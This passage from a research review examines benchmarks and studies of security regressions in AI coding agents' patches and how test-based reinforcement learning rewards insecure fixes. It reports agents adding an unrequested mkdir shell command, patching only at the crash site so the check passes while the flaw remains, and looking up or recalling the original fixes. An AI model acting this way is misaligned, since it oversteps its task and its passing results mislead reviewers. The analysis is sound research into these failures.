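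Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger warnings on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent had to read a list of the CWE types in the benchmark and choose the ones relevant to the task before writing any code. FuncPass fell from 57.0 to 50.0, and SecPass rose from 11.8 to 14.5. In the other, the prompt included the task's true CWE type, and FuncPass was 55.4 and SecPass 15.1. With either warning, more than 70% of the working solutions were still insecure.

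When the agent chose its own warnings, it produced 13 fewer working solutions and a net 5 additional secure ones. The gain in secure solutions is not statistically significant. Even if no previously secure solution had been lost, p would be about 0.06, and some were lost because they stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised more risks but focused on them so much that it neglected functional requirements.

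The agent was not good at picking the relevant risks. It chose an average of 7.2 CWE types per task, though the typical task has one, and still often missed the right one. But this can't be the main obstacle, because telling the agent the right type helped only slightly. Someone who knows that a login function is at risk of a timing leak still has to work out that accounts without passwords are the problem.

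A later experiment in *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. While developing a training method for secure coding, the researchers gave a model increasingly detailed hints. Naming the type of vulnerability barely helped, but hints that included specific attack inputs and the expected secure behaviour helped more. They concluded that the hard part is working out how a general type of vulnerability concretely threatens the code at hand. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints with access to the security tests, so the most detailed ones nearly give the model the answer. Ordinary users couldn't write such a hint unless they already knew about the flaw.

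### Starting from the change that introduced the flaw

SusVibes removes a feature from the version just before a vulnerability fix, but the flaw may have entered the code years earlier. *SecureVibeBench*, originally called SecureAgentBench, instead gives the agent the code the developer was working from when they introduced the flaw. It has 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, all involving memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer.

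The vulnerabilities come mainly from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large numbers of automatically generated inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. Each vulnerability has a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers it. To find where the flaw began, an algorithm traces the lines changed by the fix back to earlier commits that might have introduced it. The benchmark's makers then run the proof on each candidate and accept a commit only if the proof triggers the flaw in that version but not in the version before it or in the fixed version.

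Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 254 passed this check, and further filtering left 105. The strict check makes the benchmark better suited to studying security regressions. The agent starts with code in which the proof fails to trigger the flaw, so if the proof succeeds after the agent's patch, the patch has made the software less secure. Researchers don't have to decide whether an insecure new feature counts as a regression.

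SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result. It solved 46.7% of the tasks correctly, and 23.8% of its solutions were both correct and free of security findings. So about half of its working solutions failed a security check, compared with 79.3% for the best-performing set-up on SusVibes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, languages and types of flaw differ.

Some of these failures may start with the request. In one task from rawspeed, a library that decodes photographs, the request was to raise any value that is too low and to use an assertion to check that no value is too high. This was the developer's original design. It was vulnerable because an assertion stops the program when its check fails, so a malicious image that produced a high value could crash the program.

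OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the request closely, and its patch counted as vulnerable. Aider, another coding agent, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and set both a minimum and a maximum for the value, so its patch counted as secure. A language model that was told not to mention security had written the request from the vulnerable change, and it included the unsafe design. The paper presents this as an example of an acceptable request, so other requests among the 105 may have the same problem.

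### Looking for flaws beyond the known one

SusVibes counts a solution as secure if it avoids the one known vulnerability, even if it contains another. *SecureVibeBench* tries to catch other vulnerabilities by running Semgrep on the whole repository before and after each agent patch. If a patch works and avoids the known vulnerability but causes a new Semgrep alert, the benchmark labels it "suspicious". This happened with 4.9% of all patches.

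The benchmark's makers checked a sample of the flagged code by hand and found that about 11% was vulnerable, 39% was risky under certain conditions, and 50% was a false alarm. If those proportions hold for all the flagged patches, around 0.6% of all patches had a definite new vulnerability, or 2.5% including the risky ones. These estimates are rough because the sample drew equally from three agents, which may not have produced equal shares of the alerts.

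Developers' code raises many of the same alerts as agents' code. Comparing each agent's patched code with the developer's patched code, instead of with the original code, reduced the suspicious share from 4.9% to 2.6%.

One of the suspicious cases is the unrequested `mkdir` command, described in the first section, that SWE-agent produced with DeepSeek-V3.1. The proof of vulnerability for that task triggers a memory error, so it could not have detected the shell command, but Semgrep did.

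The paper suggests that agents add unrequested steps like this more often than human developers do. One example can't establish that, but such steps are a problem for any evaluation that relies on security tests alone. People write security tests for attacks they expect, and nobody would expect a change to an image library's output path to run a shell command.

### Results for newer models

The models in the main SusVibes table date from 2025. More recent scores come mostly from Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools and runs its own leaderboard on an earlier set of 200 SusVibes tasks. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* introduced the leaderboard, which also checks for agents that look up the original fix in the project's history. The table below combines the GPT-5.4 result from *Is AI Coding Safe?* with scores from a later copy of Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* and from its *Fable 5.1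 Takes the Top Spot*, published in September 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Model | Tested (2026) | FuncPass | SecPass | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3 | 7.8 | 86% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 68.7 | 8.4 | 88% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | March | 62.6 | 17.3 | 72% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9 | 11.2 | 87% |
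| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2 | 37.4 | 57% |

Until the spring, agents were getting much better at producing working code, but the code was not becoming much more secure. Cursor with Opus 4.6 had a FuncPass almost 30 points above SWE-agent with Sonnet 4, but its SecPass was only about 3 points higher. Fable 5.1, however, has more than three times the SecPass of Opus 4.6. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still fail the security tests, but the figure of "around 80%" no longer describes the best agents.

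Small differences in this table don't mean much. Endor Labs scored SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 at 55.3 and 7.8, while Zhao and colleagues measured 57.0 and 11.8 for the same combination. The SecPass for Cursor with Opus 4.6 also went from 7.8 in the earlier copy of the leaderboard to 11.2 in the later one. The jump to 37.4 is too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

Contamination could explain part of the measured progress, since the original fixes are public. Endor Labs found substantial evidence that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had recalled solutions from its training data. Testing on vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ends would measure progress more reliably.

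Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes. This model resolves about 96% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but on SusVibes it had a wider gap between FuncPass and SecPass than the much smaller model they had trained. This is partly because a model with more working solutions has more that can turn out to be insecure.

They also examined 166 of GPT-5.6 Sol's working attempts for signs of security work. Attempts were more likely to pass the security tests if they added a protection against the specific flaw under test (a correlation of 0.47), planned for that flaw (0.29), or tested for it (0.20). But attempts that included any kind of security testing were slightly less likely to pass (-0.19).

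Harder tasks may lead the agent to test more, so this doesn't mean that security testing does harm. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the labelling, so some of the security labels may be wrong. But the pattern is consistent with the prompting experiments, where general warnings had little effect. A reviewer shouldn't be reassured just because an agent's log mentions security checks.

### Why the rates differ so much

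The SWE-bench scan found confirmed vulnerabilities in about 0.5% of OpenHands' patches. In the best-known result from SusVibes, 79.3% of working solutions were insecure. The rates are compatible because the tasks, detection methods and denominators differ.

The difference in denominators accounts for the smallest part of the gap. The 79.3% covers only working solutions, and as a share of all 186 tasks the figure is 45%. The scan's rate covers every patch, but the rate for OpenHands' successful patches is at most 1.6%. When both rates cover only successful patches, the SusVibes rate is still at least about 50 times as high.

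The choice of tasks matters much more. SusVibes only includes features that a developer once wrote insecurely, so the developers' own failure rate on these tasks is 100% by construction. The 79.3% is therefore not evidence that agents are less careful than people. Most SWE-bench issues have little to do with security, and they need smaller changes, averaging about 33 lines compared with 175 for a SusVibes feature. Bug fixes also often go into code that already has security protections, while a SusVibes agent has to think of them itself.

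The detection methods differ just as much. A SusVibes test checks for a flaw known to be possible in that exact feature. The scan counted a flaw only if at least two general-purpose scanners reported it, and these scanners would probably miss many of the SusVibes flaws. For example, the agent's `verify_password()` contains no dangerous operation, and the faulty session code only lacks a comparison. In *SecureVibeBench*, where all the tasks are security-relevant, Semgrep and manual inspection gave an estimate of about 0.6% definite new vulnerabilities. That is close to the SWE-bench scan's rate, although it excludes the known flaw in each task and comes from different programming languages.

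Each figure therefore measures something different:

- The scan's 0.5% is how often OpenHands' patches for ordinary issues contain a new flaw that two scanners report and a reviewer can't rule out.
- The 79.3% from SusVibes is how often SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet repeats a known mistake when it writes a working version of a feature that developers once got wrong.
- The figure of about half from *SecureVibeBench* is how often a working change either repeats a developer's memory error or sets off a new Semgrep alert.

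Zhao and colleagues write that users who accept solutions after functional tests pass will leave vulnerabilities in the repository around 80% of the time. That figure applies only to tasks like the ones in SusVibes, and it is not the probability that an agent's next bug fix will create an exploitable vulnerability.

The scan's result fits very different rates of insecure patches in ordinary work, depending on how many flaws the scan misses. For a rough calculation, suppose that some fraction of ordinary issues are as risky as SusVibes tasks, that 45% of attempts at those issues produce working but insecure code, and that the remaining issues produce none. If the scan catches every flaw, its 0.5% figure implies that about 1% of issues are risky. If it catches only one flaw in ten, about 11% of issues are risky, and the true rate of insecure patches is nearly 5%. Running the audit's scanners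 on the SusVibes solutions would help narrow this range, because the security tests have already identified the insecure ones, so the scanners' misses would be easy to count.

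## Evidence from vulnerability repair and from pull requests

In vulnerability-repair studies, the agent has to fix a vulnerability described in a bug report. SWE-bench tasks are ordinary bug fixes, but repair studies have examined how much one passing test proves, which matters for both kinds of task. Some also check whether the repair introduced a new weakness. Pull requests from live projects are closer to ordinary work, but the evidence from them is more limited.

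### Stopping the crash without fixing the flaw

SEC-bench contains 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. For each one, the agent receives the code, an input that crashes the program, and a sanitizer report. A sanitizer is a tool that halts a program at a memory error and lists the functions running at the time (the crash stack). A patch passes if the same input no longer crashes the program. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, and it passed 97.3%.

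One task shows how a patch can pass without removing the flaw. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, a compiler prepares each program and a virtual machine runs it. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array, and the virtual machine relies on this. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

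The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, to confirm that the value is an array. This stops the reported crash, which came from assigning to part of a string, but the equivalent operation on an array still reads out of bounds. If the first argument is an array, the check passes and the virtual machine silently uses the wrong arguments.

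Codex often patched code close to the crash. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix was outside the crash stack, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks changed a function on the stack and passed. These patches aren't necessarily wrong, since there may be more than one good place to block a flaw.

Some of the other successes may come from models remembering the developers' fixes. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 25% of the agents' patches were near copies of those fixes, compared with 11% when the same kinds of models worked without an agent's tools. They suspect that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix. But the higher rate could also arise without recall, because an agent that can explore and run the code may find the right fix more often, and independently written fixes for a missing bounds check tend to look alike.

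### What stricter checks found

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch superficial and memorised fixes. They chose 213 tasks from 32 projects in which the developers' fix lies outside the crash stack. The researchers moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They also curated every reference fix by hand.

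A patch must pass checks on both security and behaviour. For security, fuzzers (programs that generate large numbers of inputs) produce variants of the crashing input, typically a few dozen. The patch fails if any of them causes a memory error in the patched program. For behaviour, the patched program must handle harmless inputs without a memory error, give the same output on them as the reference version, and pass the unit tests that the reference version passes. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed at each stage for five of the eleven agents. Atlantis is a specialised repair system from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition.

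| Agent | Original crash stopped | Related crashes stopped | Behaviour preserved | Everything passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

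Codex stops the original crash as often here as on SEC-bench, so the fall to 59.2% comes from the stricter checks. The choice of tasks still matters, because a flaw that lies far from the crash makes a superficial fix more likely. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of vulnerabilities.

The crash test is also a poor way to compare agents. GPT-5 stops the crash 18 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that lead disappears under the full validation.

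Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash and then failed another check, 41 had added a local guard that missed other routes to the same flaw. Other patches prevented the crash but changed what the program does. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but altered the number of faces in the model. A few patches rejected valid inputs. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

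Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the full validation still left part of the root cause in place.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports a similar result from a different check. It describes a Northwestern University study that checked patches for 112 security bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects using the tests maintainers had added alongside their own fixes. The newest Claude model in the study stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of those failures. In one case, an agent's correct fix failed because a test the agent had written conflicted with the maintainers' test file.

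These results are also a reason for caution about ordinary bug fixes, since the median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test. But the gap may be smaller for those fixes than on PatchBench. A repair agent has the crashing input and can keep editing until the crash stops, whereas a SWE-bench agent never sees the test used to evaluate its patch. That makes it harder to fit the patch to the test, although an agent that reproduces the example in the issue can still fix only that example.

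### How often a repair adds a memory error

Most failures on PatchBench aren't security regressions. An incomplete fix leaves an old weakness in place, and a program that gives the wrong output may be no easier to attack. Only the check for memory errors on harmless inputs tests for new weaknesses. Those inputs caused no memory errors before the patch, so any that appear afterwards are new.

On average, agents passed this check on 95.7% of tasks. Across 11 agents and 213 tasks, the remaining 4.3% is about 100 cases in which a security repair apparently introduced a memory error. Many memory errors are exploitable, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether these were.

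The 4.3% figure could underestimate new memory errors. The fuzzers ran for only 20 minutes per task and could reach only part of each program. An unchanged program would also pass automatically, so an agent that gave up without a patch could look safe. The figure doesn't cover other kinds of weakness, such as a missing permission check, because a sanitizer can't detect them.

It is also a poor guide to the rate for everyday bug fixes. These patches edit C and C++ code that already handles memory incorrectly, where a small mistake can easily cause another memory error. The same mistake in most Python code would raise an exception or give a wrong answer.

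A repair can remove a protection without causing any memory error. Buttercup, another system from the AI Cyber Challenge, stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library for identifying network traffic, by deleting the whole block that extracts information from encrypted connections. PatchBench treats this as lost functionality, but it would also be a security regression for a monitoring tool that uses the information to spot suspicious connections.

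### Repair without a crashing input

An agent that starts with a crashing input already knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it shows up. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects and gave agents no crashing input, only the code, a description of the system and its threat model (who might attack it and how). Agents had an hour to find and repair the flaws, which could be in several places.

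The 250 tasks cover 185 CWE types and eight programming languages. An attempt scores 1 if the exploits for the planted flaws no longer work and the project's functionality tests still pass, and 0 otherwise. Switching off a vulnerable feature that the tests cover therefore scores 0. Each project also had a real, publicly known vulnerability, and the researchers ensured that its published fix alone would not pass.

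Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of its attempts, and Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were within three percentage points. Given four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 79.2% of the tasks, but a maintainer would need to know which patch was good to benefit from the extra attempts. Cryptography and secrets were comparatively easy for agents. Authentication and sessions was among the hardest categories, and the best agent passed 59.8% there.

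These scores are much higher than Claude Fable 5.1's SecPass of 37.4 on SusVibes. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it makes sense that agents handle security better when their whole task is finding flaws than when they are given an ordinary bug report, which gives them much less reason to look.

The failure rate on CWE-bench is not a regression rate. A failed attempt may have left an exploit open, broken a feature, or ended because the model's provider refused the request on safety grounds. The score can also miss regressions, because *S* tests only the planted flaws. A patch that fixes those flaws but introduces a new vulnerability still passes if the functionality tests don't cover it.

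### New flaws in the 1Password study

In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password describes 6,480 attempts by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The company excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both.

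The last figure includes patches that failed to fix the old flaw as well as patches that added a new one. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile but detailed critique on a security blog, says that in the full paper 4.5% of patches, or about 270, added a new vulnerability. That means roughly 49% of all the patches failed to fix the old flaw but didn't add a new one.

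The 4.5% figure is doubtful because the two models being tested also graded the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet averaged two grades for each patch, one from the model that wrote it and one from the other model. According to flyingpenguin, the grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

One of the six cases, Copy Fail, is a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next commit, but the graders had the uncorrected version as their model answer. A direct comparison with the corrected code found the same error in 248 of 783 patches (32%). The graders had caught it in only 24 of those patches.

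If this error counts as a new vulnerability, adding the 224 missed patches raises the overall share from 4.5% to about 8%. The true share could be higher, because nobody made a similar comparison for every possible flaw in the other five cases. It could also be lower, because some of the vulnerabilities the graders reported may be false alarms.

In the Copy Fail case, the maintainers made the same mistake as the agents, so the result doesn't show that agents are worse than people. The study has no human comparison group. Its six vulnerabilities were deliberately chosen to have fixes that span several files, functions or code paths, and the results varied widely among them. The 6,080 patches give a precise average for these six, but that average is weak evidence of how agents would do on other vulnerabilities.

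1Password deliberately included wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it in some of the prompts, to imitate mistaken advice from colleagues or tools. The share of clean fixes was 31% when prompts contained only correct information and 15% when they contained incorrect information. The critique gives 65.0% for correct guidance, perhaps because the two figures count different patches or outcomes. Either way, bad advice makes agents less likely to fix the flaw, but this doesn't establish that it makes them add new ones.

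1Password also has a commercial interest in the findings. The paper launched the company's new research group, and 1Password presents the results on a page that also promotes its security products. Some of the paper's critics have relevant ties too. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. Hussain used to work for Trail of Bits, a security company that published another critique and was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the paper criticises. These interests are a reason to rely more on the released patches, which anyone can check, than on either side's description of them.

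### What pull requests can add

Pull requests show what happens when people use AI on real projects, including routine work that benchmarks tend to leave out. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*, the code-review company CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated pull requests and 6.45 in human ones, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for security issues was 1.57, so security was not an unusually weak area for AI in these data.

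The security problems that AI was most likely to introduce included insecure deserialization, which the SWE-bench scan also found, and insecure object references. With an insecure object reference, a program fetches a record by a user-supplied identifier without checking that the user is allowed to see it. Like many of the failures on SusVibes, this is a missing protection.

The ratio of 1.57 is much smaller than the elevenfold difference between Llama and developers in the SWE-bench scan, but the two comparisons measure different things. CodeRabbit's figures cover code made with AI tools in general, and a person may have directed or corrected much of it. They also count issues raised in pull requests, which aren't necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI-generated code needs more checking.

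The larger difficulty is that people and AI tools rarely do the same tasks. If developers give an agent mostly documentation and small repairs, its pull requests will look safe regardless of how skilled it is. If they use it for large features, each pull request will contain more code and probably more security problems. The SWE-bench scan avoids this difficulty because the agents and developers worked on the same GitHub issues, but no reviewer checked the agents' patches.

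Review changes how common new vulnerabilities are in the agent patches that reach users. Suppose agents submit 1,000 pull requests and 10 contain a new vulnerability. If maintainers merge 600 of them, including 3 of the vulnerable ones, the rate falls from 1% of submitted patches to 0.5% of merged ones. Scanning only merged code would credit the agents with what the reviewers caught. Scanning the first submitted version as well as the merged one would separate the agents' performance from the effect of review.

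Maintainers may also merge their own code instead of a corrected version of the submitted patch. flyingpenguin reports that the maintainers of the web server freenginx shipped their own fix in place of one from Trail of Bits, and that their version contained a crash that a client could trigger. A scan of the merged code would find that flaw but provide no information about the rejected patch.

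## What a reward based on issue tests can and cannot penalize

A human reviewer can reject a vulnerable pull request even when its tests pass. Reinforcement learning usually has no such reviewer, so the agent learns only from the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if a patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, and 0 otherwise. A vulnerable patch that passes gets the same reward as a secure one that passes. Whether training makes the agent's patches less secure on average also depends on how often secure and insecure attempts pass.

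### From the test result to the training update

Several of the studies that train models to write secure code use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. In *SecureVibe*, Wang and colleagues used groups of eight and calculated the advantage of attempt *i* like this:

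```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Here `r_i` is the reward for attempt *i*. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat an output with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat one with a negative advantage. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the `read_attachment` bug from the first section, and five pass the issue tests. Three of the five are safe fixes. The other two only add a slash to the permitted characters, which introduces the path traversal flaw.

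The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each failing attempt has an advantage of about −1.29. The two vulnerable attempts get the same +0.77 as the three secure ones.

GRPO applies this number to every token (word fragment) that the agent wrote during the attempt, so it reinforces the slash that creates the vulnerability as much as the code that fixes the bug. The update therefore makes both the vulnerable patch and the secure patch more likely.

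If all eight attempts pass, their rewards are identical, so the group provides no training signal. Wang and colleagues discard such groups. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all eight attempts in about 43% of groups. Some of those patches may be vulnerable, but the agent can learn from the difference between them and the safe ones only if the reward also includes security tests.

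### When issue tests do penalize a regression

The exception is a pass-to-pass test that happens to check a protection. Suppose the project already had a test confirming that `read_attachment("../secrets.txt")` raises an error, and the evaluation ran it. The two slash-only patches would fail, leaving three passing attempts out of eight. The advantage of the secure attempts would rise to +1.29, and that of the vulnerable ones would drop from +0.77 to −0.77, so the update would discourage the vulnerable patches instead of reinforcing them.

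A test can work as a security test even if whoever wrote it wasn't thinking about security. For example, a test may check that an invalid name raises an error, and that name may also be dangerous. A fail-to-pass test can also work as a security test when the issue describes a security flaw, because the agent has to fix the flaw to earn the reward.

This exception covers only existing protections that the selected tests exercise. It doesn't help with new flaws, such as the unrequested `mkdir` command from *SecureVibeBench*. Adding more functional tests doesn't necessarily help either. The average SusVibes task has about 67 functional tests, and by design they all miss the known flaw. The benchmark therefore shows that even a large number of functional tests can miss a flaw, but not how often this happens.

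Projects don't always test a protection, even after repairing it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, built 679 training tasks from vulnerability fixes in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. The original fix came with security tests written by the maintainers in only 347 of those tasks, about half. The tasks aren't a random sample of fixes, but protections that have never failed publicly are probably tested even less often.

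### Whether training changes the insecure share

When no test checks the relevant protection, secure and insecure patches that pass get equal advantages. The overall share of insecure patches can still change, because secure and insecure attempts may pass at different rates.

Let *v* be the share of an agent's attempts that are insecure, *q_v* the pass rate of insecure attempts, and *q_s* the pass rate of secure attempts. Among the attempts that pass, the insecure share is:

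```
v·q_v / (v·q_v + (1 − v)·q_s)
```

The insecure share of passing attempts equals *v*, the insecure share of all attempts, only if secure and insecure attempts pass at the same rate (leaving aside the cases where all attempts are secure or all are insecure). For example, if 20% of attempts are insecure and 60% of those pass, then 12% of all attempts are insecure and pass. If 50% of the secure attempts pass, then 40% of all attempts are secure and pass. The insecure share of passing attempts is therefore 0.12/0.52, or about 23%.

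GRPO also favors insecure attempts when they pass more often. In a large group where 20% of attempts are insecure, and 60% of insecure attempts and 50% of secure ones pass, the average advantage is about +0.16 for insecure attempts and −0.04 for secure ones, counting both passes and failures. These advantages are small, but training repeats the update many times. If the insecure share of each round's attempts matched its share of the previous round's passing attempts, and the pass rates stayed the same, it would rise from 20% to about 61% in ten rounds.

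This simple model treats every attempt as one of two fixed kinds, while a real agent's pass rates change as it learns. A real update also shifts the agent's behaviour much less than a full round of selection does, and what the agent learns on one task affects its work on others. The model still shows that a reward can favour insecure code without anyone intending it.

Insecure attempts might pass more often than secure ones, because a security check can be too strict and reject an input that the tests use. Writing the check also takes time, and rewards like the one in *SWE-Master* are lower if the agent runs out of time or steps. Security warnings reduced the number of working solutions on SusVibes. In *SecureVibe*, Wang and colleagues found that further training with security hints also lowered the functional pass rate on both of their training benchmarks.

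Training on issue tests could also improve security as a side effect, since an agent that reads the surrounding code carefully may be more likely both to fix the bug and to notice the protection.

Overall pass rates can't show whether training favors insecure code, because GRPO compares attempts only within a task. If agents write insecure code mostly on easy tasks, insecure attempts will pass more often overall, even when secure and insecure attempts at any given task are equally likely to pass. In that case, training would not favor the insecure attempts. To measure the effect, a study would need many attempts at each task and would have to run both functional and security tests on every attempt.

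### A constant share of a larger number

If the share of working patches that are insecure stays the same, an agent that solves more tasks will produce more insecure patches. Zhao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in SWE-agent on SusVibes. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34 of the 186 tasks, with 22 insecure solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 69, with 45 insecure solutions. About 65% of each model's solutions were insecure, but the share of all tasks with a working, insecure solution rose from 11.8% to 24.2%.

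The table adds results for newer models on the same benchmark. Some come from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which averaged each model's results over three agent frameworks, and the others come from *AuraForge*. All columns except FuncPass are calculated from the published scores. The three studies used different agent set-ups, so comparisons are most reliable between models in the same study.

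| Study | Model | FuncPass | Working but insecure, share of all tasks | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 | 11.8 | 65% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1 | 24.2 | 65% |
| Le and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1 | 31.7 | 72% |
| Le and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 68.8 | 48.6 | 71% |
| Le and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 61.1 | 75% |
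| Wang and colleagues, *AuraForge* | Qwen 3.5 4B | 12.9 | 10.8 | 84% |
| Wang and colleagues, *AuraForge* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 62.9 | 75% |

Within each study, the number of tasks a model solves varies far more than the share of its working solutions that are insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol solves more than six times as many tasks as the small Qwen model, but its working solutions are only somewhat less likely to be insecure. The insecure share isn't fixed, though, and was 57% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Endor Labs' September tests.

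Zhao and colleagues conclude from the Gemini results that current post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, improves functional correctness but not security enough. They may be right, but their evidence is a comparison of two finished models, not a training experiment, and the models could differ in size, training data and much else. The comparison also depends on which tasks it includes. On tasks that all the models in their comparison solved, Gemini 3 Pro's solutions in SWE-agent were secure about 1.3 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When Zhao and colleagues averaged over all three frameworks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, at 30.4% compared with 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

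The stronger agent's effect on security also depends on what would have happened to the tasks that the weaker agent couldn't solve. If nobody would have done them, the stronger agent adds vulnerabilities along with features. If developers would have written the code, the agent's vulnerability rate should be compared with theirs, which SusVibes doesn't measure.

### What open training sets reward

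The argument so far assumes that the reward comes from issue tests, which is mostly true in published work on repairing issues. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for software tasks. It reports that SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss all base their rewards mainly on whether the patch passes tests. R2E-Gym combines tests with verifiers that judge a patch without running it.

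Running a repository's tests thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so some projects use a substitute, such as SWE-RL's rule-based similarity score. These scores compare a model's output with a reference, and an insecure patch can also do well on them. A patch that copies the developer's fix but leaves out one check is almost identical to it, while a fix in another file that is as secure as the developer's may look nothing like it. Masud and colleagues warn that textual overlap doesn't show that code is correct or secure.

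For issue repair, the review recommends tests as the main reward, with other signals added only to reduce cost, rank patches or stabilise training. It discusses security rewards only under vulnerability detection and repair, where the task itself is a security problem, and this category excludes ordinary bug fixes.

The main open datasets supply the tasks and tests for this kind of training. The task counts below are from *AuraForge*.

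| Dataset | Tasks | Projects | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | Real GitHub issues |
| SWE-smith | about 50,000 | 128 | Bugs made by changing code until existing tests fail |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 3,468 | Issues collected automatically from pull requests |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | Issues in 20 programming languages |

Wang and colleagues write in *AuraForge* that these four datasets lack security requirements, and that R2E-Gym, which builds its tasks from commits, also focuses mainly on repairing functional issues. They had a reason to stress these gaps because they were presenting their own dataset, but Masud and colleagues describe the rewards for SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym in much the same way. Among the 2026 training recipes, *SWE-Master* and *SWE-Universe* reward the same kind of test result.

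Some tests in these datasets may still be relevant to security. SWE-smith, for example, inserts bugs that break a project's existing tests. If one of those tests checks a protection, the bug may remove that protection, and the agent is then rewarded for restoring it. Someone could estimate how common this is by removing known protections from the projects and counting how often a test fails.

Some newer training sets include security tests. All 679 tasks in AuraGym, the set from *AuraForge*, have them, and *SecureVibe* used two sets, of 560 and 200 tasks, with both functional and security tests. These sets are much smaller than the general datasets, and AuraGym is about 2% of the size of SWE-rebench V2. Their tasks also involve writing features or whole applications, so they don't directly teach an agent to preserve protections while fixing a bug.

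### Security before and after functional-only training

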